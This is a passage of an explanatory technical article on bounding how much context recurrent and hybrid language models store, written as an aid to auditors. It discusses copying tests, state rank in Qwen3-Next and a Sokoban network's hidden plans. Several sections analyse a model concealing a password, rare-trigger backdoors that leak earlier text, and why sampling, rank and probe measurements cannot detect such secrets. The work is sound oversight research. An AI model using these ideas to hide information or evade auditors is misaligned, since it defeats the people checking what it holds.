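The two smallest models did about equally well near the beginning of a text, but GPT-2 did better later. GPT-2 Medium, which has less than half as many parameters as the largest Mamba, started behind it and caught up by the end.

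In the artificial-sequence results, models with a fixed state fall behind as the context gets longer, as the theory predicts. The researchers see this as strong support for the theory, but the theorem cannot explain why it happens at these lengths. The smallest Mamba has 24 layers with 1,536 channels each and 16 state numbers per channel, which makes about 590,000 numbers, or 9.4 million bits at 16 bits each. The two parts of such a sequence share only about 2,000 bits, less than 1/4,000 of that, so the model had ample room but did not learn to use it well.

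Tests on natural text also may not show whether a model failed on a long document because its design cannot carry the dependencies or because it lacks knowledge of the subject. *L-CUBE*, a 2026 benchmark, addresses this problem by using artificial sequences like those of Chen and colleagues, with an adjustable amount of mutual information. These sequences rule out missing knowledge, but a failure could still come from training rather than the size of the state.

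### Copying and recall

The task of repeating a text exactly gives the limit its sharpest form. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, consider a recurrent model that reads a random string of L symbols from an alphabet of V and then has to write it out, always choosing the most probable next symbol. What it writes depends only on its state after reading, so it can produce at most 2^B different strings. There are V^L possible strings, and the chance of a perfect copy is therefore at most

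2^B / V^L = 2^(B − L log₂ V)

If the string contains one bit more than the state can hold, the model succeeds at most half the time. With twenty bits too many, it succeeds at most about once in a million attempts. Jelassi and colleagues also prove that a two-layer transformer can copy very long random strings. It looks up where the last few symbols occurred in the input and writes the symbol that followed them. This is consistent with the same limit, because the transformer's cache grows with the string.

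The researchers recognised that the theorem applies to real models only for extremely long inputs. In their example, 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. They also note that a model with room for its whole context might still not learn to store it. They therefore trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters, and a smaller LSTM, to copy random strings of letters.

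The transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as the best recurrent model to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The LSTM never learned to copy strings of 300 letters. In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on strings of at most 50 letters until they copied them perfectly, then tested them on longer strings. The recurrent models' accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

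The two experiments show why a failure to recall is weak evidence about capacity. A random string of 300 letters contains about 1,400 bits, and Mamba could learn to copy strings of that length if it saw enough of them. After training on short strings, the same kind of model failed just beyond 50 letters, or 235 bits. A Mamba model of this size has millions of state bits in both cases, and only the training differed.

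Jelassi and colleagues found a similar gap in existing models trained on ordinary text. They gave each model a phone book and asked for one person's number. Pythia, a family of transformers, did much better than Mamba models of similar size, although the Mamba models were better at predicting text in general. Predicting the next word rarely requires recalling an arbitrary number from far earlier in the text, so a model can do it well without learning to keep such numbers.

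In practice, state size affects recall. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) compared many designs and identified a trade-off between memory use and recall. It proposes Based, a model that combines linear attention with ordinary attention to a short window of recent tokens. Enlarging the window and the state moved Based gradually from the small memory of a recurrent model towards the recall of full attention.

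*Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) helps to explain why a larger state would help a model that has so many unused bits. A typical linear-attention layer has a state of 128 × d numbers, where d is the width of the layer. Softmax attention stores a key and a value of d numbers each for every token, so the same memory would hold its cache for only 64 tokens. For Mamba-2 2.7B, the count in bits gave a capacity of 43 million tokens. The figures differ so much because a cache of that size would use about 10 million bits for each token, though 16 bits are enough to encode it. The extra bits make the token easy to find and read, and a layer that reads its state by linear lookup also needs extra bits for this. In practice, its keys overlap and its values blur long before it runs out of bits.

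The researchers therefore changed how the layer writes, so that each token updates only a few selected rows of the state. This reduces interference between unrelated items, and each row decays fewer times. They also divided the state into several partitions that share the same attention weights, so the state could grow without adding more of these weights. Retrieval improved as they enlarged the state, and a hybrid version came much closer to a full transformer.

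A better update rule can also let a model perform as well with a smaller state. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Mamba-3* that one version of their model predicts text as well as Mamba-2 with half as many state numbers per channel, 64 instead of 128. If the rest of the design is the same, this halves the certified ceiling without making prediction worse. Mamba-3 also does better than Mamba-2 on retrieval. At 1.5 billion parameters, its average accuracy on a set of standard language tasks was 1.8 percentage points higher than that of a Gated DeltaNet model.

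The same paper gives an especially clear example of models failing at a task despite having enough memory for it. State-space models such as Mamba-2 have trouble determining whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s, which requires only one bit of memory. The two-unit network described earlier does this by multiplying a state number by −1 whenever it reads a 1. Mamba-2's decay factor is always positive, so its state can't flip sign this way. In Mamba-3, Lahoti and colleagues let the update rotate pairs of state numbers, and the model solved related arithmetic tasks almost perfectly. Mamba-2 and a version of Mamba-3 without the rotation did no better than random guessing.

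Such tests can therefore give an auditor a lower bound on what the state can hold, but not an upper bound. If a model repeats 500 random tokens, it must have carried that information. If it fails, more training, other data or a different input, such as the optimised vectors of Kuratov and colleagues, might still have produced a success.

Concealment makes the problem worse because a recall test measures only what the model reproduces. A model that was concealing a password would fail the test while still holding the password. An auditor who replaced the 671 million bits with a much lower figure from recall tests would be relying on the model to reveal everything it remembers.

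## Qwen3-Next: measured rank against importance

Counting state bits gives an upper bound far above what a model needs, and recall tests give only a lower bound. An auditor might try to close the gap by measuring how much of its state a trained model uses. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* did this for Qwen3-Next, a pair of open models from Alibaba. It measured the rank of the state in each part of the model, then removed parts to see what the model lost, and found that the parts with the lowest rank mattered most.

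### Why a limit on the state does not cover a hybrid

Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Its Instruct version answers directly, and its Thinking version writes out its reasoning first. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* says the model is a hybrid because linear attention is "fast but weak at recall", while softmax attention is slow and needs a lot of compute. In the company's experiments, a mix of three linear layers to every softmax layer did better than either kind alone. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), Alibaba has kept this design from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8.

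The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and 12 softmax layers. Each Gated DeltaNet layer has 32 heads, which work side by side, and each head has its own 128 × 128 state matrix. The whole recurrent state is therefore

36 × 32 × 128 × 128 = 18,874,368 numbers

The softmax layers add 12,288 numbers to the key-value cache with every token, so the cache outgrows the state after 1,536 tokens. At 262,144 tokens, the longest text the model handles without special settings, the cache holds 3.2 billion numbers, about 170 times as many as the state.

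A hybrid's state bits include its cache, so each new token raises the ceiling by 196,608 bits at 16 bits per number. The token itself carries fewer than 20 bits, so the ceiling grows about ten thousand times faster than the information in the text. Setting a maximum text length fixes the ceiling, but it still rules nothing out, because the model has room to store the entire text many times over.

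### Low-rank and high-rank heads

In this study, rank means the rank of a head's state matrix, not the operator rank of a layer. The researchers first prove that after t tokens this rank is at most min(t, d), where d is the width of the matrix, here 128. The state starts at zero, and each step multiplies it by another matrix, which cannot raise its rank, then adds the outer product of a value and a key, which raises the rank by at most 1. From the 128th token onwards, the bound is 128, the highest rank the matrix can have.

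A tighter bound on the rank is the number of independent directions among the keys, or among the values, that the head has written. If the weights forced all of a head's keys into a 10-dimensional space, its rank could never exceed 10, and an auditor could certify that limit. But the typical layer described in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the key after the weight matrix, which can move keys out of such a space. A low rank measured on some texts therefore doesn't guarantee a low rank on others.

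The researchers measured an effective rank, which, like the tolerance version of effective state size, counts only the singular values above a threshold. The heads split into two groups. In one group the effective rank stayed near zero, and in the other it climbed quickly and levelled off near its upper bound. The same heads fell into the same groups on different kinds of text. As a text went on, the heads also kept their relative ranks: in representative layers, the cosine similarity between the list of ranks at one step and the list at a later step exceeded 0.97. (Identical lists score 1, and two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 score about 0.75.)

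Repetitive input lowered the rank. This fits the update rule, because repeated tokens write along the same few keys while the decay shrinks everything else. Older directions eventually fall below the threshold, though they may still be present at a smaller magnitude.

The paper also offers a proof that the pattern of ranks must persist, but the proof wrongly concludes that once a head's rank stops growing for one step, it never grows again. A head that writes the same key twice and then a new one can have ranks 1, 1 and 2. The researchers measured this stability, but no theorem guarantees it for other inputs.

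### Removing each group of heads

The researchers then removed one group of heads at a time and tested the models on competition mathematics (MATH-500), school word problems (GSM8K) and finding a fact planted in a long text (needle retrieval).

| Model | Heads removed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Needle retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | None | 75.0% | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| Instruct | High-rank | 68.8% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
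| Instruct | Low-rank | 25.0% | 75.0% | 46.9% |
| Thinking | None | 78.1% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Thinking | High-rank | 65.6% | 90.6% | 62.5% |
| Thinking | Low-rank | 25.0% | 75.0% | 43.8% |

Without its low-rank heads, each model lost about half of its needle-retrieval performance and two-thirds of its score on competition mathematics. In one example, the model repeatedly reconsidered whether 2 + (−3)i equals 2 − 3i. The researchers suggest that high-rank heads take in every token and fill up with noise, while low-rank heads keep a small, low-noise space for particular patterns. They call the high-rank heads redundant and propose a pruning method that saves 38.9% of the state's memory.

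The description of high-rank heads as redundant does not fit the Thinking model well. Removing them cut needle retrieval from 90.6% to 62.5%.

The tests were also small. All eighteen scores are multiples of 1/32, so each test almost certainly used 32 items. (With 64, about half the scores should have been odd multiples of 1/64.) On needle retrieval, the Instruct model got 30 items right when intact, 29 without its high-rank heads and 15 without its low-rank heads. The claim of redundancy depends on a difference of one item, and 29 out of 32 is consistent with a true accuracy from about 75% to 98%. The fall from 30 to 15 is far too large to be chance. The Thinking model's fall from 29 to 20 is less certain, but if the removal made no difference, a gap that wide would appear only about one time in sixty. The table has no row for removing the same number of heads at random, which would show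 how much damage to expect from any removal.

The central result holds despite these doubts. The heads with the lowest rank were essential, and an auditor who assumed that low-rank heads held little that mattered would have dismissed the heads these models depended on most.

A low-rank state can still hold many bits. A rank-1 state in a single head takes 255 numbers to specify, which at 32 bits each is 8,160 bits, enough for more than 200 random eight-letter passwords.

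### Where the model keeps the needle

The pruning results show which heads the computation needs, but not where the model stores the planted fact. In *DASC*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on the Instruct model by letting it process a text, setting part of its stored memory to zero, and then letting it continue. They ran 100 examples with the planted fact at each of five depths. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero when they erased the softmax layers' cache, but only to 99% when they erased the recurrent states, so the fact was stored in the cache. They warn that this holds for simple recall, and that the recurrent states matter more when a task involves several keys, aggregation or reasoning.

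Removing low-rank heads probably did so much damage to needle retrieval because it eliminates all of a head's work, while erasing its state once leaves the head working. Before the erasure, the head has already helped to compute the keys and values in the cache, and afterwards it still processes the rest of the text, including the question.

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, a later hybrid of the same design, a dictionary of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. Just before the last token of the prompt, they replaced the recurrent states of three consecutive layers with states from a run that asked about a different word. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the question from the other run. Replacing the states of either of two earlier groups of layers in the same way had no effect. The three layers' states held the information about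 which entry to look up, and a softmax layer used it to fetch the entry from the cache.

A hybrid does not need to store a password in its recurrent state to conceal it. The password can stay in the cache, and the state needs only enough information to decide when to fetch it. Choosing among eight entries takes three bits. A pointer this small, like DiffusionGemma's hidden digit, would fit under any limit that left the model usable.

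The same experiments show that removing a component is an unreliable test of what it does. The three layers decided the answer when they were working, but when Zeng and colleagues switched them off instead of changing their states, the model still answered every question correctly because later softmax layers compensated. In the larger Qwen3.5-27B, no single group of layers could redirect the answer, but transplanting the outputs of several groups together changed 98% of answers. An auditor who tried one group at a time would have found nothing. The high scores of Qwen3-Next Instruct without its high-rank heads are therefore weak evidence that those heads carry nothing important.

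### Compressing the state

*On State Reduction in Linear Attention* measures rank without a threshold. Its effective rank, also known as the stable rank, compares all the singular values with the largest:

effective rank = Σ σᵢ² / σ₁²

Rank utilisation is the measured rank divided by the largest possible rank. In a DeltaNet model with 370 million parameters, the average utilisation was 0.053, or a rank of about 7 out of 128, and individual heads ranged from 0.01 to 0.16.

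A head can use every direction and still have a figure this low. If one singular value is 1 and the other 127 are 0.1, the effective rank is 1 + 127 × 0.01 = 2.27, a utilisation of under 2%. The head can still hold a separate value in each of the 128 directions, and later layers can scale those values up.

The researchers tested whether models need the unused capacity by removing half of the entries in each key, along with the matching entries in each query. This halves the state. They then fine-tuned the smaller model. The results for a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters were:

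| Test | Full state | Half the state |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 perplexity (prediction error, lower is better) | 16.8 | 16.3 |
| Average accuracy on standard language tasks | 59.4% | 58.0% |
| Needle retrieval in about 2,000 tokens | 93.1% | 81.9% |
| Needle retrieval in about 4,000 tokens | 81.3% | 61.9% |

The small gain in perplexity probably comes from the fine-tuning, which the full model did not receive. By the first two measures, removing half the state did almost no harm. It mattered much more on the needle tests, which are closer to what an auditor cares about because concealed context, like a needle, is a particular item the model must keep for a long time. However, the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B still found every needle with half its recurrent state removed, presumably because its cache still held the text.

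How fast a head forgets is another possible guide to what it holds. Yu and colleagues estimated this from the weights of Qwen3-Next and found a median decay factor of 0.969 per token, at which a stored value shrinks to a thousandth of its size in about 220 tokens. The estimate puts a typical value into the formula for the decay factor,

α = exp(−e^A · ln(1 + e^(a + b)))

where A and b are fixed by training and a depends on the current input. It ranked the heads fairly well by their observed decay. But if the input makes a very negative, α approaches 1 and the decay almost stops. A head that normally forgets within a few hundred tokens could therefore hold on to something much longer, given the right text.

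Part of the loss in the halved model may come from how the researchers cut the state. They deleted individual entries, but the few strong directions of a low-rank matrix can be spread across all of its entries. In *SPARE*, Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026) instead kept the directions in which the state was largest on a sample of texts. They applied this to OLMo Hybrid 7B, another mixture of Gated DeltaNet and softmax layers, and kept a quarter of the state without fine-tuning. Average accuracy on six retrieval and question-answering tests was 61.6%, compared with 60.1% for the full model and 45.7% when they cut the state to the same size by deleting entries.

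The weak directions thus contribute little to ordinary questions, at least in a model that also has a cache. As with the layers that Parnichkun and colleagues shrank, we can infer little from an average about directions that only rare inputs use. But the compressed model cannot store anything along the directions that Wan and colleagues removed. Its recurrent state takes up 12.7 mebibytes (about 106 million bits) for every input, down from 50.6. A low rank can lower the certified ceiling on the recurrent layers if the design enforces it, but not if it is only measured on samples.

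## A secret revealed only on a rare input

Samples are least informative about behaviour that almost never occurs. Suppose a recurrent model reads K random bits, such as a cryptographic key, and keeps them in its state. It then receives one more input, which is a particular trigger phrase with probability e, independently of the bits. If the trigger appears, the model writes out all K bits. Otherwise it gives the same harmless reply, whatever the bits were.

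Place the cut just after the secret. Let A be the secret, T whether the trigger arrives, and Y the reply. The mutual information between past and future is then

I(A; T, Y) = I(A; T) + I(A; Y | T) = 0 + (1 − e) · 0 + e · K = eK

because the trigger and the harmless reply give no information about the secret, and the full disclosure gives K bits. For K = 1,000 and e = one in a million, past and future share 0.001 bits.

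The rank is very different. For a one-bit secret, the matrix of joint probabilities is:

| Secret | No trigger, harmless reply | Trigger, reply "0" | Trigger, reply "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1 − e)/2 | e/2 | 0 |
| 1 | (1 − e)/2 | 0 | e/2 |

The last two columns are independent, so the rank is 2. For K bits, the matrix has 2^K rows, and the trigger columns form a diagonal block with e/2^K on the diagonal. The rank is therefore 2^K, and its logarithm is 1,000 bits, or more if the model also carries other information across the cut. Making the trigger rarer scales down the trigger columns but leaves the rank unchanged as long as e is above zero.

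Mutual information is so low here because it averages over inputs, and the average depends on who chooses them. Someone who knows the trigger can send it every time, so e = 1 and the same model reveals 1,000 bits. An auditor who tries 100,000 typical inputs has a 9.5% chance of finding the trigger. If the trigger were a string of 64 random bits, an auditor who tried a billion random strings per second for a century would have only about a 16% chance of finding it.

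### Between the average and the worst case

Entanglement entropy is also an average, and it is nearly as low as the mutual information. If the amplitudes are the square roots of the probabilities, it is very close to H(e) + eK, where H(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an event of probability e happens. Here H(e) adds only 0.00002 bits.

Physicists also use a family of measures called Rényi entropies, which give more or less weight to small singular values:

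S_α = log₂(Σᵢ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

The pᵢ are again the squared, normalised singular values. At α = 0 the formula gives the logarithm of the rank, and as α approaches 1 it gives the entanglement entropy. For the 1,000-bit secret:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the rank (α = 0) | 1,000 bits |
| Rényi entropy with α = 1/2 | 980 bits |
| Entanglement entropy (α = 1) | 0.00102 bits |
| Rényi entropy with α = 2 | 0.000003 bits |
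| Mutual information | 0.001 bits |

A rare enough trigger also makes the value at α = 1/2 misleadingly low, though that value otherwise looks like a good compromise. The value is about K − log₂(1/e) as long as the trigger is easier to guess than the secret. If the trigger is itself a string of 1,000 random bits, the value falls to 2 bits.

*Entropy scaling and simulability by Matrix Product States* (Schuch, Wolf and colleagues, 2007) uses a very similar state for a different purpose, to study whether low entropy guarantees that a matrix product state with a small bond dimension can approximate a quantum state. In its example, both halves of a chain are blank with probability 1 − p, and otherwise the first half holds a random string of N bits and the second half repeats it. The rank across the middle is 2^N + 1, but the always-blank state, which has bond dimension 1, approximates the full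 state with an error of only √p. If p is one in a million, the error is 0.001, even though the approximation contains none of the strings.

They then put N² independent copies of this state side by side, with p = 1/N. The entropy of any block of the chain stays at or below 4 bits for every N. But about N of the copies now contain a string, so the always-blank chain is almost always wrong, and a good approximation needs a bond dimension that grows exponentially with N. Low entropy at every cut therefore does not imply that a small memory is enough.

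The rank reflects the secret's full size, but an auditor can rarely calculate the rank directly. The matrix for a 1,000-bit secret has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, and its small singular values (again using amplitudes) are about 10⁻¹⁵⁴ times the largest, far below the roughly 10⁻¹⁶ accuracy of double-precision arithmetic. A smaller sampled block has rank 1 unless it includes the columns for the trigger. The rank is a worst-case measure only if the matrix has a column for every possible future, so in practice an auditor has to derive it from the model's design.

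A high rank is also weak evidence of a secret, because the small singular values that raise it can come from a slight bend in a curve as well as from a hidden password. The logistic function of u + v, for example, had full rank, although a matrix of rank 2 approximated it almost perfectly.

### Stored and visible information

Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies prediction, distinguishes the information a process stores from the information its past reveals about its future. In *Time's Barbed Arrow*, Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney (2009) group all pasts that lead to the same probabilities for every future, and call these groups causal states. Someone who knows the current causal state can predict the future as well as someone who knows the whole past.

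The statistical complexity C is the entropy of the causal states, or the average number of bits needed to record which state the process is in. The excess entropy E is the mutual information between past and future. E cannot exceed C, and *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (2011) defines C − E as the process's crypticity.

In the example of the rare trigger, every secret leads to different probabilities for the future, so there are 2^K equally likely causal states. C is then 1,000 bits and E is 0.001 bits, which leaves a crypticity of 999.999 bits. (The theory usually assumes a process whose statistics stay the same over time, but the definitions also work at a single cut.)

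Crutchfield and colleagues illustrate crypticity with the random insertion process, which repeats this cycle:

1. Emit a random bit.
2. If it was a 0, emit another random bit.
3. Emit a 1 and start again.

The process has three causal states: A at the start of a cycle, B just after it emits a 0 in step 1, and C when the next symbol must be a 1. Half of the cycles have two symbols and half have three, so the average length is 2.5 symbols. Every cycle passes through A and C once, and half of the cycles also pass through B, so the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Their entropy is 1.522 bits.

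An observer who sees the entire future but none of the past cannot always tell A from B, because from either state the process may emit two 1s and start a new cycle. The probability of being in A and then doing this is 0.4 × ½ = 0.2, and the probability for B is 0.2 × ½ = 0.1. So in 30% of cases the observer knows only that A is twice as likely as B, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. In all other cases, the future determines the state. On average, the future leaves 0.3 × 0.918 = 0.276 bits of the state unknown, so E = 1.522 − 0.276 = 1.246 bits.

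The process must distinguish A from B because the difference affects what can come next, but 18% of the stored information never becomes visible. Crutchfield and colleagues give a crypticity of 0.876 bits for this process because they also count the 0.6 bits that remain hidden when one reconstructs the past from the future. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009) uses only the forward direction, which is the relevant one for a model's memory.

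They also compare two processes with equal storage. The Even Process emits 1s only in blocks of even length, and the Golden Mean Process never emits two 0s in a row. When every choice is a fair coin flip, each process has two causal states and a statistical complexity of 0.918 bits. In the Even Process, an observer can always recover the state by counting the 1s before the next 0, so all 0.918 bits are visible. In the Golden Mean Process, the state records whether the last symbol was a 0. The next symbol is a 1 two-thirds of the time, and that 1 is equally likely to have followed either state, so only 0.252 bits are visible. An auditor who measured the mutual information would conclude that the second process has about a quarter of the memory of the first.

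Crutchfield and colleagues warn that an analysis based only on mutual information "misses an arbitrarily large amount of a process's structure". Statistical complexity, C, corrects this for secrets that the model rarely reveals, but not for those it rarely receives. If only one past in a million contains a key and all the others are blank, C is also about 0.001 bits. The worst-case version of C is the logarithm of the number of causal states.

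The number of causal states can be far larger than the rank. The linear memory that stores every bit in one binary fraction u has rank 2 if its readout is linear. But after n bits it has 2^n causal states, because each value of u gives slightly different probabilities for the future.

For a model whose state depends only on what it has read and written, these quantities come in a fixed order:

E ≤ C ≤ H(Z) ≤ B

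Z is the model's actual state, and B is the number of state bits. The middle step holds because two pasts that leave the model in the same state give the same future probabilities, so Z determines the causal state. Z may also contain information that never affects any output, which C does not include.

### How trained networks represent what they store

A process's hidden state is often uncertain, so a predictor has to keep a probability for each possible state, and these probabilities make up its belief state. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network to predict the next symbol of artificial processes. They then tested whether a single linear map could convert a network's internal activations into the correct belief states.

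The angles between belief states matched the angles between the mapped activations almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.99 and 1.00 for both transformers and LSTMs. (An R² of 1 is a perfect match.) Untrained networks gave a poor fit, so the structure came from training.

Two of the processes show how much a small rank can leave out. Mess3 has three hidden states and three symbols. Its rank across any cut is at most 3, so past and future share at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. But different pasts lead to infinitely many belief states, which form a fractal inside a triangle. The Bloch Walk also has rank 3, yet no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate it. The networks represented both processes with a few continuous numbers, limited only by arithmetic precision.

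Training a network to predict the next symbol also favors storing information that does not affect that symbol. In episode 36 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Riechers explained that a network will distinguish between two pasts with identical next-symbol probabilities if they lead to different futures. A network that merged them would lose information it needs to predict later symbols.

In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained transformers on five independent processes whose outputs they combined into single symbols. The data did not mark the five parts. A belief state over all the combinations would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10. The transformers' activations shrank to about 10 dimensions during training, although some of the models had room for all 242.

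This is another reason not to infer a bond dimension from the number of active dimensions. The combined process has rank 243, which allows up to 7.9 bits across a cut. An auditor who treated the 10 dimensions plus a constant as a bond dimension would set the limit at log₂ 11 = 3.5 bits, but that limit would not apply because the later layers can combine the five beliefs nonlinearly.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, have since shown that a network not only contains such representations but uses them. They trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simple agents that respond to each other, then replaced the part of the activations representing the belief about one agent with the belief from another sequence. This moved the model's predictions about 98% of the way to the correct ones for the new belief, though such edits did not work well for some of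 the processes they tried.

These are small networks trained on processes that the researchers designed, so they knew which belief states to look for. An auditor searching for an unknown secret wouldn't know what to look for. Riechers and colleagues' fit also weights common contexts more heavily than rare ones, so its score can be near-perfect even if something unusual happens in contexts that hardly ever occur.

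### Information that looks random

Even unlimited samples would not settle the question if the auditor's computing power is limited. In *Quantum Pseudoentanglement*, Aaronson, Bouland and colleagues (2022) construct quantum states whose entropy no efficient test can determine. They choose a secret set of n-bit strings and give each string an amplitude of equal size, with plus and minus signs in a secret pattern. The rank across any cut cannot exceed the number of strings in the set, so the entropy can be only slightly more than log n. But an observer with a reasonable amount of time and number of copies cannot distinguish these states from completely random ones, whose entropy is proportional to n.

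"Reasonable" here means at most some fixed power of n, and the proof assumes that there are functions even a quantum computer cannot efficiently invert. Any efficient test gives nearly the same results for the low-entropy and high-entropy states, so it cannot certify that the entropy is low. *Pseudoentanglement in constant depth* (2026) notes that researchers have since used such states to show that estimating entropy is hard in general.

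Aaronson and colleagues also show that testing whether a state has bond dimension at most k takes at least on the order of √k copies of the state. This is no obstacle for k = 1,000, but for a limit of 100 bits, k is 2¹⁰⁰ and √k is about 10¹⁵.

An auditor who can read a network's weights knows more than an observer who can only measure copies of a quantum state, but reading the weights does not always help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a network can give it hidden behaviour that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with full access to the network.

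Detection is sometimes easier when the trigger arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. An attacker starts with a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and changes the function's output on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender then sees a function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

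A defender with unlimited computing power can learn from random samples what the function should output on this input, and raise an alarm if the actual output differs. With m samples, the prediction is wrong with probability at most about V/m, where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. The chance that any of the samples includes an altered output is at most about mε. Both bounds can be small for the same m only if ε is much smaller than 1/V. Although rarity makes a secret harder to detect with an average, it helps this defender because the samples are less likely to include altered outputs.

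Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for every function that a circuit of reasonable size can compute. They also give efficient defences for simpler classes, such as small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, and their negative result does not rule out defending a particular trained network. Still, an auditor who finds no dependence between a model's past and future cannot conclude that there is none, because the test may have used too few inputs or too little computation to detect it.

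### Why a size limit still holds

Past and future share at most B bits, where B is the number of state bits. The proof does not depend on how often the trigger arrives or on what an observer can compute, so it also covers the case where the trigger always arrives. In that case, past and future share K bits, so K ≤ B. Encrypting the secret does not change this, because the model still needs a different state for each secret.

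The limit is useful only if the state is small. In Mamba-2 2.7B, a 1,000-bit secret would take up less than two millionths of the state.

The limit also applies only to information from the context. A secret stored in the weights during training is the same after every past. If a model outputs only this secret when the trigger arrives, its past-future matrix has rank 1 and it needs no memory of the past. A small state therefore cannot rule out a backdoor, but it limits how much of the earlier text the backdoor could leak.

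## A Sokoban-playing network and the size of a plan

Hidden planning is harder to limit than leaks of earlier text, because a plan can be very small. The size of a plan is easiest to judge in a network whose plans researchers can read. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

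In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network with 1.29 million parameters, using a design from Guez and colleagues (2019). They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. The network lost a little reward with every move, gained some for each box on a target, and gained more for finishing the level. They did not give it a planning procedure or a simulator of the game.

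The network has three convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every square of the grid and combine each square with its neighbours. It runs all three layers three times before each move. Each layer keeps 64 numbers for every square of a 10 × 10 grid, so the state has

3 × 100 × 64 = 19,200 numbers

After training, the network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set.

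### Reading the plan from the state

The researchers looked for a plan using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. For each square, one probe predicted which way the player would next push a box off it, if at all. Its F1 score, which penalises both false predictions and missed pushes, was 86.4% on hard levels. It correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

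A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also made the smallest change to the state that would lead the probe to predict a different direction, then let the network play on. The box moved in the new direction 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. A second probe predicted the player's own steps fairly well, with an F1 score of 72.3%, but making the same kind of change with this probe redirected the player only 7.1% of the time. The network's behaviour thus depends mainly on the planned routes of the boxes.

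In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) independently found plans with a causal effect in the same kind of network. The plans formed in a way that strongly resembled a search running from both ends at once.

The plan improves while the network waits. Six extra rounds of computation before the first move raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, mostly because the network stopped pushing the first box too early. Without this extra time, the player sometimes walks in a circle and touches no box, which costs reward and achieves nothing on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. Several tests suggest that the cycles serve to gain computing time:

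- The plan was worse than usual when a cycle began (an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at other times) and improved about 60% faster per step during the cycle.
- Six forced waiting steps at the start eliminated about three-quarters of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the player then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

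An observer could see the pacing, but not the plan that was forming in the meantime.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in the same trained network. Half of the state consists of 96 channels, each a map with one number per square. The other half, the cell state, matters less. Replacing it with its average at the start of each step reduced performance by about 21%, while doing the same to the channels left no level solved. The researchers found that 59 of the 96 channels store future moves, and called them path channels. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that if a box reaches that square, the player will push it right.

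Kernels, the small grids of weights that connect neighbouring squares, build the plan in four stages:

1. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and start short path segments next to them.
2. Others extend these segments one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They extend a path more strongly in a straight line than around a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the extension. The same kernels pass the negative values back along a blocked path and erase it, so a different branch can grow.
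4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

In one level, the path growing backward from the target ran into a wall. Negative values then travelled back to an earlier junction, and the network found the correct route from there. Forcing the values at the wall to be positive made the planned path go straight through it. The same intervention, repeated on 512 levels in places where part of a plan was about to fade, prevented the fading in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 49% in those for imminent moves. Having separate channels for distant and imminent moves also lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions, since one channel can hold the later move until the earlier one is over.

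The network depends on a plan that it stores from step to step. The researchers tested this by erasing what the path channels had stored at each step, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current picture of the board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

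The researchers could also insert plans into the network's state. They started it with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion, and the network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. The network favours whichever route connects first, which is usually but not always the shortest.

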